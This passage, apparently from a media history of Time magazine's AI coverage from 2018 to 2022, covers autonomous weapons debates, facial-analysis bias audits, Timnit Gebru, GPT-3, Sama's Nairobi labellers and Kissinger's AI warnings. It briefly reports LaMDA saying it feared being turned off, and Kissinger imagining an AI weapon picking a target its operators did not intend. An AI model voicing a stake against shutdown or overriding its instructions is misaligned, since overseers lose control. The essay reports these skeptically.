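Perrigo tested the two views against the history of bombing cities. Diplomats tried repeatedly to ban it before the Second World War and failed. "And then it became normal," Sharkey said. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Europe alone. This doesn't show that a treaty would have prevented those deaths, and the diplomats' failure suggests that states were unwilling to give up something so useful. But the example is at least as much of a problem for Scharre's view, because Britain and Germany could each bomb the other's cities, and fear of retaliation did not stop either for long.

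Perrigo's other case was Syria, whose government used nerve gas although international law forbids it. Scharre's theory would predict this, because the victims could not respond in kind. Yet the gas at times drew more condemnation than the bombing, which had killed many more civilians, and this is the stigma Sharkey hoped for. Fear of retaliation can restrain states that are able to hurt each other, but it does little to protect people who cannot hit back or cannot tell who attacked them. If autonomous weapons became as cheap as the 2015 signatories expected, more attacks would be on such people, which is a reason to want a treaty even if Scharre is right about the great powers.

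### Bias, blame and *Slaughterbots*

Perrigo also discussed concerns more often raised about civilian software. He explained that neural networks process vast amounts of data and "modify their own algorithms in response to results", so even their creators do not know exactly how they work. This is a fair summary of training, but a reader might wrongly conclude that every such weapon would keep rewriting itself in the field. Schwarz warned against assuming that a decision is neutral because a machine made it. She also asked who would be responsible if facial recognition misidentified someone and a weapon killed them.

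Perrigo gave no example of a biased system, although researchers had published evidence of bias in facial analysis earlier that year. His worries also applied more to some of the weapons he discussed than to others. A drone that homes in on radar signals does not need to recognise faces, whereas one that hunts for individuals would have all the weaknesses of the software it uses to recognise them. Still, he introduced a new kind of risk to Time's coverage of machines that kill, which was that people could lose control of a weapon that was not especially intelligent because they did not understand it and could not say who was to blame for it.

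Perrigo turned last to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell made and released on YouTube in November 2017, the day before an earlier round of talks. In the film, an arms company presents tiny drones that carry explosives and use facial recognition. The buyer chooses targets by characteristics such as age, sex and uniform. Four men run from the drones and die within seconds, and terrorists later get the weapons. Perrigo made clear that the film was fiction and described it only after he had set out the real weapons and the arguments. He also reported that it had not worked, since the campaign called 2017 a "lost year for diplomacy". But he left out the 2015 letter, so readers did not learn that Russell had been making this case for years with the support of thousands of other researchers.

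Time later corrected an error in the article about which weapons the Convention bans. According to the correction, the Convention regulates landmines but does not ban them. This matters for the campaign's prospects because the ban on anti-personnel mines came from a separate 1997 treaty, which willing governments negotiated without waiting for the major military powers.

### Project Maven, Libya and the conference of 2021

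Searches found no Time article on Google employees' protest against Project Maven, Google's decision to let the contract lapse, or the AI principles it then published. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video, which could help the military aim its strikes. Five days before Perrigo's feature appeared, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter against the project. Dozens resigned in May. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google told staff on 1 June that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019, but did not promise to refuse other military work. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance, which Fortune covered in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher,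 2018).

Maven was not an autonomous weapon under Sharkey's definition, because the software interpreted images and did not fire at anything. That may be why Perrigo left it out. He described a contest between governments and campaigners, but the Google protest showed that the engineers who supplied the technology could also affect the outcome. Their influence did not last, as Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and went ahead with a new Pentagon contract in 2026 despite strong opposition from staff. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that such protests had become harder to organise because automation was reducing the number of employees.

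The second event was a UN report on the civil war in Libya, which drew attention in the spring of 2021. Forces of the Government of National Accord had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating opponents the year before. The UN's investigators wrote that the weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", as quoted in UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Some publications suggested that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time. In NPR (2021), Ulrike Franke, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties, and Jack McDonald, of King's College London, noted that the report did not make clear whether it had been in its autonomous mode. Perrigo's feature had already described the same uncertainty about the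 Harop.

The third was the end of the diplomatic effort that Perrigo had described. On 17 December 2021, after eight years of discussion, the Convention's review conference closed in Geneva without agreement even to begin negotiating a treaty. The Convention works by consensus, so each of the major powers had a veto. Wareham had told Time in 2018 that she was optimistic because all of them were "in the same room". Human Rights Watch (2021), a leading member of the campaign, blamed major military powers for obstructing what most countries wanted.

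## Bias, facial recognition and language models, 2018 to 2022

On 7 February 2019, Time published Joy Buolamwini's guest essay *Artificial Intelligence Has a Problem With Gender and Racial Bias*. It gave readers an example of biased software, which Billy Perrigo's 2018 feature on autonomous weapons had not done. As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini had found that some facial analysis software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She wrote the essay for an issue about optimism, guest-edited by the film director Ava DuVernay.

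Buolamwini had tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was wrong about lighter-skinned men no more than 1% of the time and about darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time. She named IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and said leading companies' systems had failed to correctly classify the faces of Oprah Winfrey, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams.

Her figures came from *Gender Shades*, a February 2018 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru. Lighter-skinned men dominated the existing collections of test photographs, so a program could score well on them and still do badly on other people. Buolamwini and Gebru made a more balanced collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each face by gender and skin type, then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company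 Megvii. Each product was right about 90% of the time overall, which hid the differences between groups. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 21% (Microsoft) to 34.7% (IBM) for darker-skinned women.

Amazon was not in that study. A second audit, by Inioluwa Raji and Buolamwini, added it, and Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits when she testified to a congressional committee that June. By then, all three original companies had released new versions before the second audit, which found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped to about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Megvii and 17% for IBM, while Amazon's was 31%. The essay in Time did not distinguish between the two studies, so readers could not tell that the 35% was an earlier error rate for IBM. Although the issue was about optimism, the essay oddly left out the most hopeful result in the research,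 which was that companies had fixed much of the problem within months of being named.

Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and had tested facial analysis, whereas its police customers used facial recognition. Buolamwini replied that if a company sells one biased product for analysing faces, its other face products are probably biased too. Amazon was right that the 35% does not measure how often police software picks out the wrong person, but both kinds of program learn from photographs of faces, and a shortage of darker-skinned women in those photographs can make both less accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union had separately tested recognition in 2018, using Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour.

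Buolamwini wanted a moratorium on police use of both technologies, including on drones and body cameras. Her reasons were the errors and the history of racist police violence, and the second would remain even if the software were perfect. She had also launched a pledge against lethal uses of the technology, and three companies had agreed to sign it. Three months after the essay, San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition.

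### Timnit Gebru and the parrots paper

Perrigo mentioned the city bans in *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022), his Time profile of Buolamwini's co-author. It appeared on 18 January with the print headline "Bigger than Bias". He also listed false arrests, discrimination in health care and pervasive surveillance among the harms of AI, but described no cases. The profile marked the launch of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which came exactly a year after she lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team.

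Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa and came to Massachusetts as a refugee from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. She told Perrigo that she once called the police after someone assaulted her friend, a Black woman, in a bar, and that the officers handcuffed the friend. She was also influenced by a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that estimated for judges how likely defendants were to reoffend. It found that among people who did not reoffend, the software was more likely to rate Black defendants as high risk. Perrigo left out the software company's reply that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings can be true, because if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both standards of fairness. Someone has to choose between the standards, even with better data.

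Perrigo also slightly misdescribed *Gender Shades* as a study of how well facial-recognition systems detected people. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested how well software guessed people's gender. Amazon's objection had depended on the difference between these technologies, and three years later Time was still confusing them.

Gebru lost her job over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. It made three main criticisms of large language models. First, training them takes a great deal of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change are the least likely to benefit. Second, the training text is too large for anyone to inspect, and its size does not make it representative, because some people write far more on the internet than others and harassment drives some away. Third, a model learns which words tend to go together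 but has no access to what they mean. The paper called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it repeats patterns of words without understanding them and picks its words by probability. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with human writing, and may trust text that has no understanding behind it. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to put more effort into choosing and documenting their data before building larger models.

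The first two criticisms do not depend on the third, which is much more contested. Predicting text very well might require a system to form some internal picture of the world, but such a system would still absorb prejudices from its data. Perrigo reported the comparison with parrots without quoting anyone who disagreed. His main outside source, Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter, called the paper "essentially canon" in responsible AI.

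Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. By her account, she replied that she would remove the names only if the company explained its objections and said who had made them, and that she would otherwise resign after settling matters with her team. She also emailed women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". On 2 December 2020 Google said it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, citing that email as behaviour unfit for a manager. Gebru says she was fired. Google's version, that she resigned, is hard to accept without qualification, because she had offered to leave only under certain conditions and at a later date. Google also said that the paper ignored its safeguards against bias and its progress on energy efficiency. It made no further comment for the profile, in which nearly all the people Perrigo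 quoted sympathised with Gebru.

Perrigo wrote that hardly anyone in AI still disputed that systems can absorb society's biases, and that Gebru wanted people to ask who builds AI, who benefits and who decides. The history of *Gender Shades* helps explain this shift from bias to power. Microsoft could reduce its error rate while keeping its product, its customers and its control over both. A face-recognition system that worked equally well on everyone would be fairer, but it would also be a better surveillance tool. Gebru told European lawmakers that the best protection was "curbing the power of the companies who develop it". That claim is harder to test than an error rate, and it leaves open who should hold the power instead. DAIR, with $3.7 million from large foundations, was not in a position to compete for it.

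Gebru had long rejected the fears that Time printed in 2014. In an unpublished article written after a 2015 conference where she was one of only a few Black people, she said she was worried about AI because the men developing it were so alike, and "not because of the risk of rogue machines taking over". The two fears are compatible, since a small group under little outside control might also be careless with a dangerous machine, but neither Perrigo nor Gebru made that connection.

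Time named Gebru to the Time 100 that spring. Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the tribute, which the Ethiopian site Addis Insight reposted as *Timnit Geberu among Time 100 most influential person* (2022). Noble, whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* is about racism in search engines, stated as fact that Google had fired Gebru. Perrigo had left that point open four months earlier.

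### GPT-3, image generators and LaMDA

In *An Artificial Intelligence Helped Write This Play. It May Contain Racism* (August 2021), Time covered rehearsals at the Young Vic theatre in London, where three dramatists were writing a play live with OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. One expert described GPT-3 as "very fancy autocomplete", and Time explained that the model had learned from about 570 gigabytes of text, mostly from the internet.

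In rehearsals, GPT-3 kept casting a Middle Eastern actor, Waleed Akhtar, as a terrorist or a rapist. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist in Dublin, told Time that she had asked GPT-3 when a Black woman would be justified in killing herself, and that it had produced a passage calling Black people a plague. The rehearsals are better evidence of bias, because the prejudice came up repeatedly without anyone asking for it. Birhane's question was loaded, so the answer shows that GPT-3 could produce such a passage, but not how often it would.

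Birhane also said that such systems "do not create or understand". Time balanced this with the playwrights, who found some of the output useful, and with a forecast by Sam Altman of OpenAI. He expected programs to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and to make scientific discoveries after the next decade. By 2026 AI was making discoveries in mathematics, so even Altman had been too cautious. Birhane's warning about stereotypes has proved more accurate than her view of what the models could do.

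Time's *Fun AI Apps Are Everywhere Right Now*, published in June 2022, was mainly about image generators. More than 200,000 people a day were using Dall-E Mini, a free program that drew crude pictures on request. OpenAI had kept its own, much better Dall-E from the public because of the harm it might do, but had published a paper about it. Boris Dayma, a programmer in Houston, told Time that he could not have built his imitation without that paper. Withholding Dall-E did little to contain the technology because OpenAI had published the method. Another programmer had trained a text generator on 4chan, a forum notorious for racism, and Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, had to take it down.

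Time reported that OpenAI was giving only selected users access to GPT-3, but the company had dropped its waiting list the previous November. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead at Google, predicted that the public's understanding of the technology would "fundamentally shift" by the end of 2022. Her forecast held up well, as ChatGPT came out a month before the year ended. By then, Time had put Dall-E 2 on its list of the year's best inventions.

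The same article covers Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who claimed that June that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Searches found no Time article devoted to him. Lemoine's group was testing LaMDA for hate speech, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, and the conversations persuaded him that it was self-aware. In one of them it produced statements that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* that, by Lemoine's account, Google had suspended him after he published transcripts. AI researchers overwhelmingly thought he was wrong, according to Kahn's (2022) Fortune article, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. The main reply was that a model which learns to continue human conversations will produce human statements about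 feelings whether or not it has any. Lemoine had also joined several sessions together and edited some of his own questions, though not LaMDA's answers, according to his introduction to *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). LaMDA's statements were therefore very poor evidence that it had feelings, though this does not prove that a machine cannot have them, a problem that Time's 1996 cover story discussed at length.

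Time treated the claim as an example of "breathless fandom", along with a remark by OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever that psychology would apply more and more to AI. It then quoted Bender, who wanted companies to educate the public about what the technology really did. Time did not mention that Bender and Mitchell had both written the parrots paper with Gebru. The critics of language models in Time were experts, unlike the celebrities of 2014, but several were close colleagues, and readers could easily have mistaken one school of thought for a consensus.

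### The workers in Nairobi

In *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Perrigo (2022) reported on a different kind of harm, to the workers behind the software. Nearly 200 people in Nairobi watched videos of murder, rape and child abuse to decide what Facebook should remove. They worked for Sama, a Californian outsourcing company that labelled data for technology firms and called itself an "ethical AI" business. Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and read hundreds of pages of emails, contracts and payslips.

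Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour, and those from other African countries about $2.20. Managers expected them to decide on each item within 50 seconds. Several moderators had not known what the job involved when they applied. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led more than 100 colleagues in demanding double pay and threatening to strike. Sama flew in two executives from San Francisco and within weeks fired Motaung, who was drafting the papers to register a union. It accused him of bullying colleagues and endangering its relationship with Facebook.

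Sama told Time that there had been no strike and that it paid triple the Kenyan minimum wage. Its late founder, Leila Janah, had argued in 2018 that much higher pay would distort the local labour market. Her argument may explain why Sama did not pay American wages, but it is not relevant to whether applicants should know that they will be watching murders.

The story had quick results. Two weeks later, Sama announced pay rises of 30% to 50%, as Perrigo reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (2022). In May, Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Nairobi. *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya* (2022) covers the lawsuit. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* also credits the investigation with leading to a successful vote to form a union.

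Perrigo reported on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, that Sama had also been working for OpenAI when the first story appeared. OpenAI wanted a program that could detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse in text, so that it could filter ChatGPT's output and clean the training data of later models. From November 2021, about three dozen Sama workers read and labelled passages to train the program. Some of the passages described child abuse or torture. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers told Time that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70, and said that the $12.50 rate also covered buildings, managers and benefits.

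Sama cancelled the work eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Managers told four workers that the reason was Perrigo's first investigation. Three days after he published it, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing supports the workers' account, though both reasons could be true. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling the company that the labelling had been "a way to provide for our families". Exposure had raised the workers' pay but did not protect their jobs. In January 2023 Sama also stopped moderating for Facebook, which eliminated about 200 jobs.

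### Existential risk before ChatGPT

In November 2021, Time's interview *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* returned to the large-scale dangers that had dominated the magazine's AI coverage in 2014. Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, was 98 and had written a book about AI with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He imagined a war between the United States and China in which an AI weapon, told to hit one target, decides that another fits its instructions better. He said nobody could know in advance how two forces with such weapons would interact, so the world would be one of "potentially total destructiveness".

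Nick Bostrom's argument also centred on a machine that follows its instructions in a way its makers did not intend. Kissinger's machines, however, only have to act faster than people can, as the mobilisation plans of 1914 did in his comparison, and need not be superintelligent or outwit anyone. He and Schmidt wanted small groups of experts to work out limits, as professors had once developed the idea of nuclear arms control. Schmidt also proposed that rival countries agree on how fast such systems may run.

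The interviewer pressed Schmidt on his own part in speeding everything up at Google, and he answered, "I did, I am guilty." Time was less thorough on weapons, and did not mention that a US government commission chaired by Schmidt had opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons earlier that year. Kissinger also spoke of a "Deep Think" computer that learned chess in four hours by playing itself. He almost certainly meant AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, but Time did not correct the name.

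AI risk next appeared in an August 2022 cover story on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022) profiled one of the movement's founders, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who argued that people should give great weight to the interests of future generations. Bajekal listed four risks that had convinced him he was living at a pivotal time: "climate change, man-made pathogens, nuclear weapons, and advanced artificial intelligence". On the website, the words about climate and pathogens link to Time's own coverage, while those about AI link to a Vox explainer.

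Bajekal gave more attention to the movement's money, most of which came from two technology billionaires. One was Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fund had committed more than $130 million in four months, mostly to causes concerned with the long-term future. Time had named him to the Time 100 in the same year as Gebru. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
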